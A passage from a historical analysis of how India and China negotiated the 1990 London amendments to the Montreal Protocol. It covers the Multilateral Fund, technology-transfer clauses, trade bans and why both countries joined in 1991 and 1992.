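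This advice appears to have decided the matter. In June the environment ministry met CFC producers and users and tentatively estimated the cost at $2 billion, of which $1.2 billion was to redesign plants and produce substitutes and $800 million was to keep the plants running for ten years. The ministry sent the estimate to UNEP, and from then on senior officials led India's delegations.

### The amendments of August 1989

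India presented its amendments in Nairobi, at a working group session from 28 August to 5 September 1989. Some developed countries objected that India, as a non-party, had no right to propose changes to the treaty and should find a party to sponsor them. The Indian delegation took this as an attempt to silence it and threatened to walk out. The meeting let India speak, but ruled that only parties could propose amendments in future.

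India's main proposals concerned five articles:

| Article | Rule in 1987 | What India proposed | Result in June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(9)(c) | Changing the schedule of cuts takes two-thirds of members, who must account for at least half of members' consumption | Drop the consumption test, or give developing countries a matching veto | Two-thirds of members, including a majority of developed and a majority of developing countries |
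| 4.2 | Developing members may not export CFCs to non-parties | Lift the ban, or extend it to developed members | Extended to every member |
| 5 | Developing members have a ten-year delay and a ceiling of 0.3 kg per person | No limits on developing countries' consumption, with a review by 1999 | Delay and ceiling remain |
| 13 | General financial provisions | Name the specific means of transferring money and technology | A fund, set up under Article 10 |
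| 19 | Developing members lack the ordinary right to withdraw | Equal rights to withdraw | The same procedure for all |

Under the consumption test in Article 2(9)(c), nothing could pass if the United States and the European Community both objected. Developing countries used too little of the controlled chemicals to have such a veto. This mattered because the members were already planning deeper cuts. Some developing countries wanted more than India did. UNEP records a proposal that no decision affecting developing countries could pass without the consent of every developing member present.

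Developing countries could already block decisions if they voted together, so the final rule changed less than it seems to. By mid-1990, they made up 26 of about 60 members, and any 21 members could deny the rest a two-thirds majority. Under the new rule, 13 of the 26 could block a decision. The larger gain was formal equality, since developing and developed countries now each had the same veto as a group.

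India's one clear defeat was over Article 5. It wanted to remove the limits on developing countries, arguing that they served no purpose because these countries used far less than the ceiling and most would not reach it within a decade. But the proposal would also have removed the later cuts, on which the treaty's protection of the ozone layer depended. Even other developing countries refused to support it, telling India that the scientific evidence made such a demand hard to defend. They did agree that developing countries should not have to follow a faster phase-out unless rich countries supplied the technology and money.

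**Article 13.** India found support for spelling out how money and technology would reach poor countries, but countries didn't settle the details until the London meeting. The working group had generally agreed at a session on finance the week before that only members should receive aid, which UNEP describes as an incentive built into the treaty.

The original clause in Article 19 was apparently meant to stop developing countries from using the ten-year delay and then leaving before their cuts began. India objected to the unequal treatment, and the members agreed to change the clause. A right to leave would not fully answer a complaint of coercion, because a country that left would become a non-party and face the trade bans again.

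### Two opposite remedies for the export ban

India proposed that the members either exempt developing countries from the export ban in Article 4.2 or extend the ban to developed countries. Either change would make the rule equal, but the first would weaken the treaty's pressure on countries that hadn't joined, while the second would strengthen it.

The parties chose the second option at their London meeting. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the new text, which requires "each Party" to ban exports of the original CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1 January 1993. The change, made partly because India had complained, meant that a country outside the treaty would lose every supplier inside it.

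The choice probably suited the developed countries. They were about to stop making CFCs, so they gave up little by losing customers outside the treaty. Tolba, UNEP's head, had also opened the Nairobi session by proposing to end exports to non-parties in January 1991, two years sooner, "as an incentive for non-parties to accede". The members did not adopt his date, but India's second remedy served the same purpose.

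India may have objected to coercion even though it offered to tighten an embargo on countries like itself. It made its own CFCs and had some to spare, so it would have lost little if the protocol's members stopped selling to it. As long as it stayed outside, it might even have gained, because the ban would have removed French and American competition for customers such as South Korea.

The clauses India left alone are better evidence of what it objected to. None of its main amendments touched the import bans in Articles 4.1 and 4.3, which threatened its exports of CFCs and refrigerators if it stayed out of the treaty. If the Indian government had mainly objected to being forced to join, it would probably have at least tried to soften these bans. It may have judged that the members would never agree, but it also proposed abolishing all limits on developing countries' consumption, which had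 no chance either.

China had more to lose from the wider export ban. It could not yet make enough CFCs to meet its own demand, and Zhao and Ortolano report that imports supplied 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. Yet China was among the developing countries that proposed the amendments in Geneva in November 1989. Either it already expected to join before 1993, or it valued a common front with India more than its access to foreign CFCs.

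India could no longer propose anything itself, so in Geneva it asked Mexico to convene the developing countries and sponsor their amendments. The meeting agreed to change Articles 2(9)(c), 4.2 and 19, and the agreement still held in March 1990. This largely settled the discriminatory clauses seven months before the London meeting, while the arguments over money and technology went on until the end.

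### Delhi, Beijing and a factory in Iraq

In September 1989 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, warned a summit of non-aligned countries that states unable to afford clean technology would have to develop without due regard for the environment. He proposed a "planet protection fund" to which every country would give a share of its national income, raising about $18 billion a year. Gandhi's party lost power at the end of the year, but the new government under V. P. Singh kept India's policy on ozone.

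From 23 to 25 April 1990, India hosted 18 developing countries in New Delhi to agree a common position before the London meeting. Six of them, including Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia, had joined the treaty and could speak for the others in London. The rest, above all China and India, had bargaining power because they had not joined. The conference again made demands about terms. It declared that developing countries would carry out the treaty only if they had access to substitutes and technology on a non-commercial basis, and it wanted rich countries to pay all the extra costs.

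At the conference the Indian environment ministry proposed that China and India consult regularly, especially before either decided to join. China responded well, and the two governments stayed in close touch until the London meeting. The countries had fought a border war in 1962 and still disputed the border, and India's foreign ministry hoped that working together on ozone would improve relations. The arrangement also made it harder for rich countries to win over one of them and isolate the other.

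China was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs in the developing world, but India had done more to draft amendments and organise other governments. Both could threaten to expand production.

India appeared to make that threat in March 1990, though its negotiators had not intended to. At an informal meeting in Geneva, European Community delegates raised press reports that an Indian company had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq. The Indian delegates replied that the deal showed how urgently the two sides needed an agreement if they wanted to control the spread of CFC technology, and the Europeans seem to have taken this as a threat.

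The Indian delegates had not known about the contract, because the industry and commerce ministries had approved it without telling them. Madhava Sarma, who led the delegation, defended India in public but privately urged the government to review the deal because it was damaging India's image. The contract was a failure of coordination, which the delegates made some use of, and not an act of retaliation, which would have suggested that India was complaining of coercion or containment.

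The episode also exposed a gap in Article 4. Neither India nor Iraq belonged to the treaty, so none of its rules applied to the contract. Members could refuse to buy what the Iraqi plant made, but they could not stop one non-member from building a factory for another. The trade bans would become less effective if more countries with the ability to build such plants stayed out, and by May 1990 only 26 of about 130 eligible developing countries had joined.

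The London meeting adopted the rewritten articles on 29 June 1990. Maneka Gandhi, by then India's environment minister, said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. China's representative spoke of useful progress. According to UNEP, both promised to recommend the amended treaty to their governments, but these promises did not commit either country to join.

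## June 1990: the Multilateral Fund and the dispute over technology

The amendments governments adopted in London on 29 June 1990 made membership more demanding. Rich members had been due to halve their CFC use by 1998. They now agreed to halve it by 1995, cut it by 85% by 1997 and end it by 2000. The amendments also added controls on two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Developing members kept their ten-year delay, but they would now have to phase out CFCs by 2010, whereas the 1987 text had required them only to halve their use.

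The phase-out removed the permanent gap between American and Indian allowances, since both would now end at zero. Developing countries took little part in the talks about how fast the phase-out should be. Madhava Sarma, who had led India's delegation in Geneva, told Rajan that developing countries would accept any timetable as long as they had ten extra years and a fund paid their extra costs. The hard bargaining in London was therefore about money and technology.

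### What the Fund covers and who pays

The amended Article 10 set up a Multilateral Fund to meet developing members' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of replacing controlled chemicals. Suppose an Indian factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and puts half a pound of CFC into each. To switch, it needs $1 million of new equipment and a substitute that costs $2.50 a pound more, which adds $125,000 a year. The Fund could pay for the equipment and, during a transition period, the extra cost of the substitute, minus anything the factory saved by switching. It would not pay for a second production line, because that expense comes from ordinary growth rather than from giving up CFCs.

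The list of eligible costs in UNEP's report of the meeting also includes patents, royalties, retraining, research, imported substitutes and losses from closing a CFC plant early. The Fund could pay for new plants to make substitutes, up to the capacity lost when old ones closed. This partly addressed Indian officials' fear that their country would shut its factories and then depend on Northern suppliers. It is also evidence against containment, since governments that wanted to keep India out of the chemical industry would hardly have offered to pay for its new factories.

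An earlier draft, in UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Second Meeting* (1990), would have excluded joint ventures in which a company from a developed country owned more than half. Negotiators dropped the idea in May, saying that existing international agreements barred them from treating national and international firms differently. As a result, the Fund could pay a multinational to convert its own plant in a poor country.

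Developed members pay according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, and no country pays more than 25% of the total. For 1991 to 1993 this came to $13.3 million a year for the United States, $7.1 million for Japan and $6.3 million for the Soviet Union. The money must be additional to existing aid. A country may provide up to a fifth of its share directly to a developing member.

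Developing countries had wanted each rich country to pay in proportion to its CFC consumption in 1986. Tolba recommended the same in UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990). The United States accounted for roughly 35% of rich countries' consumption in 1986, so it would have paid about $56 million over three years instead of $40 million. Rajan thinks developed countries also did not want to appear to be compensating poor countries for damage, because similar claims might follow on other issues. Developed countries eventually paid all the compulsory contributions, but their shares were not based on how much each had polluted.

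### Equal votes for donors and recipients

A 14-member Executive Committee runs the Fund, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, with at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a proposal, even if all seven members of the other group support it.

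The full membership sets the Fund's budget and overall policies under the same double majority, so developing countries cannot increase the budget on their own, and donors cannot impose conditions that most developing members oppose.

A government wary of donor control would naturally have compared the ozone fund to the International Monetary Fund, where the main contributors hold most of the votes. If votes in the ozone fund had strictly followed contributions, the United States, Japan, West Germany and France would have held 55% of them, and India and China none. The voting rules mattered because the Fund pays only "agreed" costs, and the rules determined whose agreement was needed. A committee controlled by donors might have decided that an Indian plant for making substitutes was an unnecessary expense, and offered to pay for imports from Du Pont instead. Equal votes would let developing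 members refuse such an offer, but donors could still refuse to pay for the plant.

Rajan gives several reasons why developed countries accepted equal votes at the Geneva talks in early March 1990. They badly wanted the remaining developing countries to join. The Fund existed only to help those countries, so it made sense to give them a say in how it spent the money. Equal representation was also better for donors than the usual UN rule of one vote per state, which would have given developing countries a majority. Finally, developed countries still expected every member to contribute. In May they gave that up and agreed that contributions from developing members would only "be encouraged", a point the Indian delegation was surprised to win with so little debate. The votes remained equal, although only developed countries now had to contribute.

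The donors did secure a large role for the World Bank, which they trusted more than a new institution. The members invited it to manage the investment programme, but under the committee's authority. The committee had to approve any project costing more than $500,000. China and India had no seats at first because they had not joined the protocol. But the members agreed that either group could change its representatives during the committee's first three years, so both countries could take seats if they joined.

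### The first $240 million

The Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined, by which they chiefly meant China and India, so a third of the possible total depended on new members. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, said when she opened the meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

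The estimates of what poor countries needed covered different periods and are hard to compare:

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Indian environment ministry, June 1989 | Converting India's industry and running the plants for ten years | $2 billion |
| Preliminary study of India, early 1990 | India's extra costs up to 2010 | $1.2 billion |
| UNEP's consultants, early 1990 | All developing countries, over 10 to 18 years | $1.8 to $5 billion |
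| Chinese delegation, June 1990 | China's costs in the first three years | About $40 million |

The study of India was presented to negotiators as very preliminary, according to UNEP. Its estimate of the cost up to 2010 fell from $1.2 billion to $120 million if Indians went on refilling their existing equipment with CFCs, although about $140 million a year would remain after that. The study also assumed that equipment using substitutes would need more energy, which might not be true, and it left out savings from recycling. Chris Patten, Britain's environment secretary, told Parliament that the British aid programme had paid for a study of India's costs (Hansard, 1990), which was probably this one. Even so, *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) later reported that the Fund was expected to spend $2 billion on India's phase-out.

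China's figure was close to Tolba's estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times, and would have used up half of the extra $80 million. India's $1.2 billion, spread evenly over 20 years, comes to $60 million a year, more than the $53 million a year the Fund initially had for all countries. India did not have to freeze its consumption until 1999, so it could have spent much less than $60 million a year at first, but Tolba expected costs to be higher in the early years.

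Even the full $240 million was only 5 to 13% of what UNEP's consultants thought developing countries would need. The main offer to China and India in London was the commitment in Article 10 to meet all agreed incremental costs, and governments had put a figure on that commitment for only three years. One non-member, which UNEP does not name, noted at the meeting that the arrangement was temporary and that the article on technology was still unsettled, but said it would seriously consider joining.

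### The United States opposes new money, then accepts it

Until the spring of 1990, negotiations over the Fund seemed to be going well. By early March, every delegation in Geneva had accepted that the money should be additional to existing aid, although one had first asked what "additional" meant. Delegations were divided between two designs, though not simply along North-South lines. China and the Group of 77, together with Finland and the Netherlands, proposed a fund with compulsory contributions from rich countries. Britain preferred a "safety net", run by the World Bank, for costs that other aid did not cover.

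On 9 May, the United States told the next Geneva meeting that the World Bank should pay out of its existing resources and that any new contributions from donors should be voluntary. A White House spokesman called it "more sensible to use existing institutions", according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990).

The World Bank did not have the money for this proposal. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990), the Bank's representative told the meeting that it could take responsibility for the programme only with additional funding.

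The policy came from John Sununu, President Bush's chief of staff, and Richard Darman, the budget director. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department had wanted to go along with the other governments, but the White House overruled them. Influential officials worried less about the cost of the fund than that poor countries would demand similar funds for other problems, above all global warming. In The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*, Senator Claiborne Pell put the American share at $25 million to $75 million over three years, a sum that can hardly explain the policy.

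Washington faced pressure at home and abroad. The Group of 77 and China expressed "deep dismay" in a joint statement. The European Community and the Nordic countries also objected, and told developing countries they hoped to change the American position. They had some leverage, because governments increasingly agreed that the amendments should be adopted together or not at all. Tolba warned that the treaty could unravel, and Thatcher appealed to Bush personally. Politicians from both American parties also pressed for a change, as did CFC manufacturers, which stood to sell more substitutes if more countries joined the treaty. Time reported that Senator Al Gore called the policy "pigheaded and obstinate" and predicted, correctly, that Sununu would back down.

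On 15 June, five days before the final talks began, Sununu announced that the United States would support a fund after all. An anonymous administration official told the Associated Press that refusing to help heavy producers such as China and India would keep them from signing (Roanoke Times, 1990). The treaty had banned imports from non-members since January, but this one remark suggests that American officials did not expect the ban alone to bring in China and India.

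The administration attached conditions. It still wanted the biggest contributors to have the most votes, and in London it also argued that contributions should be voluntary. Other governments quickly rejected both ideas, and the United States dropped them.

The White House had more success in limiting the Fund's use as a precedent. *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (Sununu, 1990) set out three tests for any such fund: adequate scientific evidence of the problem, strong evidence that the remedy would work, and a reasonable and predictable cost. The amended preamble echoes all three, referring to a "scientifically established problem", a "predictable" amount of money, and the "substantial difference" that money can be expected to make. Article 10 adds that the Fund is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Maneka Gandhi nonetheless said soon afterwards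 that the amended treaty would be an excellent model for developing countries in later negotiations.

### Technology that governments did not own

Money alone would not help India if nobody would sell it the technology to make substitutes. At the New Delhi conference in April, developing countries rejected the argument that governments could not make companies share their technology, pointing out that developed countries often intervened in free markets when it suited them. The following month, representatives of several multinationals told negotiators that their companies would decide on purely commercial grounds whether to share technology, and would impose whatever conditions they chose.

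Developed countries backed the companies. They said that their laws and economic practices did not allow them to force a firm to hand over its technology, and that doing so would discourage firms from inventing anything better. A further practical difficulty, which Tolba had explained in Geneva, was that patents were of little use without the know-how to work them, and only the owner had that. Many of the new processes were patented in only a few countries, so firms elsewhere could already use them legally but still needed the know-how. A government could perhaps set a patent aside, but it would have more trouble making an unwilling company share its know-how.

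In London, a delegate from a developing country complained that rich countries passed laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology, yet claimed they could not guarantee exports of ozone-friendly technology. It was fair to question their effort, since they were using the law only to block exports, but forbidding a company to sell technology is legally much simpler than forcing it to sell.

Maneka Gandhi told the developed countries that if they kept trying to "clutch your patents to your chest", they might not have a world in which they needed patents. At a press conference she said she would not sign anything that would ruin India's own manufacturers and leave the country dependent on Northern substitutes. This was the closest India came to complaining publicly of containment. But she wanted the treaty to provide better access to technology, and she accepted the compromise that followed,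 so her complaint was mainly about unfairness.

India, China and Malaysia took another approach as well. If rich countries could not guarantee technology, they argued, poor countries could not guarantee compliance, and the treaty should link the two. Developed countries feared that this would create a legal loophole. Tolba's drafts, in UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Technical Co-operation* (1990) and UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), and in the versions that followed, trace how the wording changed:

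| Date | What rich members must do about technology | What the text links to money and technology |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | "Facilitate access" to it | Poor members' obligation is "subject to" them |
| 25 June | Take "every practicable step" to ensure its transfer | Fulfilment of the obligation is "subject to" them |
| 28 June | The same | Still open: "fulfillment" or "capability to fulfill", "subject to" or "depend upon" |
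| 29 June (adopted) | The same | Developing the capacity to comply, and compliance itself, "will depend upon" them |

The wording mattered because an obligation "subject to" a condition arguably lapses when the condition fails. A country could have declared that the technology had not arrived and carried on making CFCs. "Depend upon" can be read as only a prediction that countries without help will not manage to comply. The final wording uses the weaker "depend upon", but applies it to compliance as well as to the capacity to comply, so each side could claim to have won.

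### What Articles 5 and 10A promise

The new Article 10A requires every member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach developing members quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". It does not guarantee that this will happen. China had asked in 1989 for technology "free of charge", and the New Delhi conference had asked for it on a non-commercial basis, but neither phrase is in the final text.

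The Fund partly made up for this. A company could still charge for a licence, but the Fund could pay the royalties, which dealt with India's objection to the price as long as the committee agreed to pay. The Fund did not solve the problem of a company refusing to sell at any price. Patten told Parliament that governments could not guarantee transfers because they did not own the technology, but he thought companies such as Britain's ICI were keen to discuss terms with India.

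Under Article 5, a developing member that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because the financial or technological help was inadequate. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country. The members also agreed to review the arrangement by 1995 and, if necessary, change developing countries' timetable.

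This protection is weaker than a right to stop complying, because it ends at the next meeting unless the members extend it. Without consensus, an extension requires majorities of both developed and developing members, so the obligation remains if the two groups disagree. But the trade bans in Article 4 apply to countries outside the treaty, so a member would not face them for falling behind due to lack of help. For a government unsure whether the money would come, joining was therefore less risky than the phase-out date alone suggests. The clause linking compliance to help is still in force and has since been extended to newer chemicals, according to the consolidated text in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

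Ministers settled the technology clauses only on the last day, after the United States made what The New York Times called a last-minute concession (reprinted in the Roanoke Times, 1990).

### What India and China said on adoption

China had already announced on 28 June that it would recommend joining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*. When the members adopted the amendments the next day, Maneka Gandhi and then China's representative promised to recommend the new text to their governments.

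The amendments had removed the original treaty's unequal rules on exports, voting and withdrawal, which discriminated against developing countries. When Maneka Gandhi called that treaty discriminatory, she cannot have meant the trade bans themselves, because the amended text she was praising kept them and extended the export ban to every member.

In an interview soon afterwards, she said that India had agreed to sign because the developed countries "agreed to all our conditions". She was exaggerating, since India had not obtained guaranteed access to technology and had failed to remove the limits on developing countries' consumption.

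India's government had not yet decided to sign. On 7 August she told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the conference had "largely accepted" India's position on money and technology. But she also said the government was still considering its stand on the treaty, and she described what would follow "in case India does join".

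## 1991 and 1992: why China and India joined, and what the trade threat contributed

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The Dutch government's treaty database lists these dates for both the original treaty and the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, since each country acceded to both texts on the same day. Pfluger says both signed in June 1990, apparently mistaking their delegates' promises to recommend joining for signatures. Both governments waited after those promises, so causes other than the Fund, including the trade bans, may have influenced their decisions.

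According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), China's delegate told the members in Nairobi in June 1991 that China had studied the phase-out with experts from the UN's development agency, drawn up a three-year plan, set up the technical bodies it needed and completed the legal formalities. This suggests that the government was carrying out a decision it had already made.

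India's two-year delay is harder to explain. A new government took office in June 1991 in the middle of an economic crisis, which may have made ozone a lower priority. India also lost little by waiting. The concessions were already in the text, and the bans on exports to countries outside the Protocol and on imports of products containing CFCs would not begin until 1993. India acceded about six months before the first ban took effect.

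Many other governments also joined late. Nine states joined in 1991, 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993, excluding those that inherited membership when a larger state broke up. About two-thirds of the 1993 group joined before June, around the time the product ban began. The trade bans probably hurried some of them, but the Fund was also starting up in those years, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

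### China's reasons

Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund a driving force in China's decision to join. They also list other reasons, including export markets, access to new technology, concern about the ozone layer, and China's wish to look cooperative and keep a leading voice among developing countries.

If China had stayed out of the treaty, it would have lost foreign customers for its refrigerators, as well as the foreign suppliers of many of its CFCs and a tenth of its halons.

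However, these pressures fell on different firms. Pfluger distinguishes large industries with substantial exports, such as refrigeration, from small ones such as foam making, which sold mostly within China. A foam maker with no foreign customers had little to fear from an import ban, so its main inducement to change was money. The government had to consider both kinds, and the amended treaty offered something to each.

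Either refrigerator exports or the money alone would have given China good reason to join when it did, so the date of accession doesn't show which weighed more. Within a week of China's accession, the members meeting in Nairobi adopted the list of products that they would stop buying from non-members, which included refrigerators. They also raised the Fund's three-year total from $160 million to $200 million because China had joined.

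Most of the money had been promised but not paid, and the Fund had received only $12.7 million by then. Apart from China, only two countries had ratified the amendment that gave the Fund its permanent legal basis, and the amendment did not take effect until August 1992. China therefore either trusted the rich countries to pay or had enough other reasons to join that it could risk their not paying.

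Pfluger counts China's environment agency among those pressing for accession, because it stood to gain responsibility and money. Zhao and Ortolano report that the agency won the job of running the programme over stronger ministries, and that by 1999 its ozone office had more than 40 employees, when the whole agency had about 200. The office's officials also got training and trips abroad. But Zhao and Ortolano offer these gains as a reason why China complied with the treaty, and the office did not exist until 1992. The agency may have foreseen the gains, but they are weak evidence about why China joined.

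**Scientists and prestige.** Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion in 1984, and this work helped persuade the head of the state science commission to send observers to a UNEP meeting in Rome in May 1986. When China joined, many delegations in Nairobi congratulated it. One raised its contribution to the Fund to $2 million and said it looked forward to the day when everyone had joined and members could "tear up" the parts of the treaty that dealt with outsiders. This counts against the idea that the trade bans were meant to contain China, as does the fact that they stopped applying to China once it joined.

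### India's reasons

The treaty had fewer domestic supporters in India. Pfluger, drawing heavily on the political scientist Holly Sims, writes that the environment ministry thought the phase-out would be costly, difficult and unpopular, and that scientists would rather have worked on local pollution. Many small firms feared that the phase-out would bankrupt them. The government did not know who all the users of the chemicals were.

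Most voters were indifferent. A vocal minority cared about relations between rich and poor countries, and some of them saw the treaty as "green imperialism", the use of environmental rules for economic or political gain. Gandhi later told Sims that she had tried to explain the choice at an election rally near a tiger reserve in Bihar. According to The Hindu, she asked the crowd, "Do you want a refrigerator, or a tiger?"

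Rajan's account is more favourable. Politicians from most Indian parties welcomed the amended treaty, and many people thought India had got the best deal it could. Pfluger thinks India saw no chance to gain prestige, whereas Rajan thinks its officials cared a good deal about looking responsible. The two accounts are partly about different things, because people can approve of a bargain without being eager to carry it out. Not everyone approved, though. In March 1992, three months before India joined, the environmentalist Anil Agarwal published an article calling the treaty "a noose on the future".

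Gandhi herself defended one of the less equal terms, the lower limit on CFC use per person. Soon after the London meeting she asked how India could go on using CFCs "just because we want to be one-up over them". Lok Sabha (1990), the record of India's lower house, shows that the complaint of unfairness came up again in August, in a written question about whether the amendments had removed the provisions that discriminated against developing countries.

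The most detailed evidence on Indian industry comes from Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of country studies for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Shipra Das interviewed officials and 20 firms for one of its chapters on India, and concluded that India joined mainly for the prospect of money and technology. The trade bans mattered less, Das found, because India made most of the chemicals it used.

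Some Indian industries were nevertheless exposed to the trade restrictions. Users of halon 1301, a chemical for fixed fire-fighting systems, imported all of it. Plans for the new CFC plants called for exporting about 70% of their output, and refrigerator makers had begun selling to Zambia, Indonesia and the Middle East. Pfluger writes that India had "little export trade" in these industries, which fairly describes its sales at the time but leaves out the exports it hoped for. By 1992 the government was opening up the economy and counting on exports for growth, so it had more reason to worry about trade than in 1989.

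Das's interviews took place several years after accession, when many of the firms were asking the Fund for money and so had a reason to stress the Fund's importance. Das also points out that countries rarely admit that economic pressure made them join a treaty. For both reasons, the study may understate the effect of the trade bans.

But the CFC exports themselves were not worth much. If India had exported 10,000 tonnes a year, more than it made in total in 1989, at the 1987 price of 50 cents a pound, it would have earned about $11 million a year. By the early estimate, giving up the chemicals would cost it about $60 million a year. India would not have accepted that cost just to protect its CFC exports.

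India's fear of depending on foreign firms proved reasonable. After India joined the Protocol, its producers tried to buy the technology for HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant. Jha and Hoffmann report that the suppliers asked for $25 million, about three times what the Indian firms thought it was worth. When the Indian firms tried to negotiate, the suppliers would sell only if they received a majority stake or the Indian firms limited their exports. People in the industry thought the suppliers feared Indian competition.

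### Thailand and South Korea

Two other Asian countries show what the trade bans could do without payments from the Fund.

| Country | Joined | Where it got its CFCs | Exports at risk | Money from the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | July 1989 | Imported all of them | Electronics, air conditioners | The Fund did not exist yet |
| China | June 1991 | Imported 40% in 1991 | Refrigerators | Yes |
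| South Korea | February 1992 | Imported 56% in 1991 | Electronics, refrigeration equipment | No, and it was expected to contribute |
| India | June 1992 | Made most of them | Planned CFC exports, some refrigerators | Yes |

Thailand joined a year before governments created the Fund. It made no CFCs, but its growing electronics industry used them to clean parts and exported most of its output. The Thai study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection concludes that fear of trade sanctions was the strongest inducement to join, and that money played little part.

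South Korea had even more at stake. Industries that used the controlled chemicals exported goods worth $20.3 billion in 1995, about a sixth of the country's exports. Its market for CFCs was worth only about $50 million a year. A ban on goods made with CFCs could therefore have cost it about 400 times what the chemicals were worth.

The amended treaty gave South Korea almost nothing in return for joining. It used 0.62 kilograms per person, twice the limit for a developing country, so it joined without the ten-year delay and was expected to pay into the Fund. By 1993 it had cut its use to 0.29 kilograms per person, and in 1994 the members allowed it the delay. But South Korea accepted a resolution that countries reclassified in this way should not ask the Fund for money.

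This is fairly strong evidence that the trade bans could bring in a country that exported a lot, though South Korea's delay weakens it. South Korea joined only four months before India, which the Korean study takes as a sign that trade mattered less than people sometimes argue. The study attributes the delay partly to South Korea's ability to make its own CFCs, but its figures show that in 1991 the country made about 12,300 tonnes and imported 15,500. The amended treaty would have cut off those imports, more than half of the country's supply, from January 1993. South Korea may have waited until the bans were close.

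Part of the threat to electronics was also empty, since in 1993 members gave up the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. Thailand and South Korea had already joined, so a threat that members could not have carried out may have influenced both countries' decisions.

South Korea's accession may in turn have affected India's. South Korea was a possible buyer of India's surplus CFCs, but once its membership took effect on 27 May 1992, it had to refuse CFC imports from non-members. India joined about three weeks later. There is no evidence that Indian officials considered the loss of this market, and a few weeks is a short time for a government to change its mind. Still, the example shows how a country that stayed out could lose export markets as others joined, even if the rules stayed the same.

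### How payments and trade bans work together

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that payments of this kind can promote cooperation only when countries want sufficiently different things. In Pfluger's summary of the argument, payments will probably also need to be backed by an effective threat, such as trade sanctions. Differing priorities made a deal possible in the ozone case, because rich countries cared more about the ozone layer than about the cost of the Fund, while poorer countries cared more about growth.

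A simple model shows why the threat might be needed as well. Call the cost of complying c and the Fund's payment F. Let t be the value of the trade at risk, meaning what the country would lose if all its trading partners stopped buying and selling the goods concerned, and let s be the share of those partners inside the treaty. A country that stays out loses t × s. Joining pays if

F + t·s > c

The model leaves out the country's reputation and the benefit it gets from its own emissions cuts. Both would make joining more attractive. The numbers below are illustrative, with a compliance cost of 100 and trade worth 150.

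| Fund pays (F) | Share of partners inside (s) | F + t·s | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60 | No |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | No |
| 50 | 0.4 | 110 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.8 | 120 | Yes |
| 110 | 0 | 110 | Yes |

If 40% of its trading partners had joined, neither the trade threat nor a payment of 50 would be enough on its own to make the country join, but the two together would. The threat lowers the payment needed from 100 to 40, which saves the donors money.

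The payments also make the threat stronger. Each country that joins for the money must stop trading in these goods with the countries still outside, which raises s for those countries. If the payments bring in enough countries to raise s from 0.4 to 0.8, the next country will join without being paid. South Korea, which joined without a payment, seems to fit the fourth row.

In the last row the payment is larger than the cost, so the country would join with or without a trade ban, and the ban isn't needed to explain its decision. On paper India was close to this position, since the Fund had promised to meet all its "agreed" extra costs.

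India could not be sure that the Fund would agree. An Indian programme later put the cost of the phase-out at $1.96 billion, which the Fund's committee never accepted. By July 1998 the committee had approved about $49 million, or 2.5% of that. Das gives the example of refrigerator compressors, for which a preliminary estimate put conversion at $107 per kilogram of chemical replaced. The World Bank's guideline allowed $36, and the committee cut that to $14. Most of India's costs were not yet due, so the 2.5% is not a fair measure of what India would eventually get. But an official who in 1992 expected this kind of bargaining would have set F well below c, and the trade threat would then have mattered more.

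The ten-year delay lowered c. Suppose India's bill had been a single payment of $1.2 billion, and India could earn 8% a year on money it set aside. To pay in ten years instead of at once, it would need to set aside only about $556 million ($1.2 billion divided by 1.08 to the tenth power). The delay would then be worth $644 million, more than two and a half times the Fund's budget for its first three years. These figures are illustrative too, because India would have paid gradually and the result depends on the interest rate. At 4%, India would need to set aside about $811 million.

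The delay and the Fund partly substituted for each other. Postponing the bill saved money for whoever would pay it, which meant the donors if the Fund covered everything and India if it covered nothing. The delay was therefore worth more to India the less India trusted the Fund to pay.

If India expected the Fund to cover 80% of the $556 million, it would have had to find about $111 million itself, and the trade at risk would have had to be worth more than that to justify joining. CFC exports of $11 million a year, even if they lasted forever, would be worth about $138 million at an 8% discount rate, and only part of that would have been profit. So the CFC trade alone would probably not have persuaded India to join, unless it also expected to sell a lot of refrigerators or valued its reputation highly.

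### Does a threat in the background still coerce?

One could object that this account understates the pressure the treaty put on China and India, since a threat can affect what people do without being carried out or even mentioned. The trade bans were in the treaty throughout the negotiations, and all the negotiators knew it.

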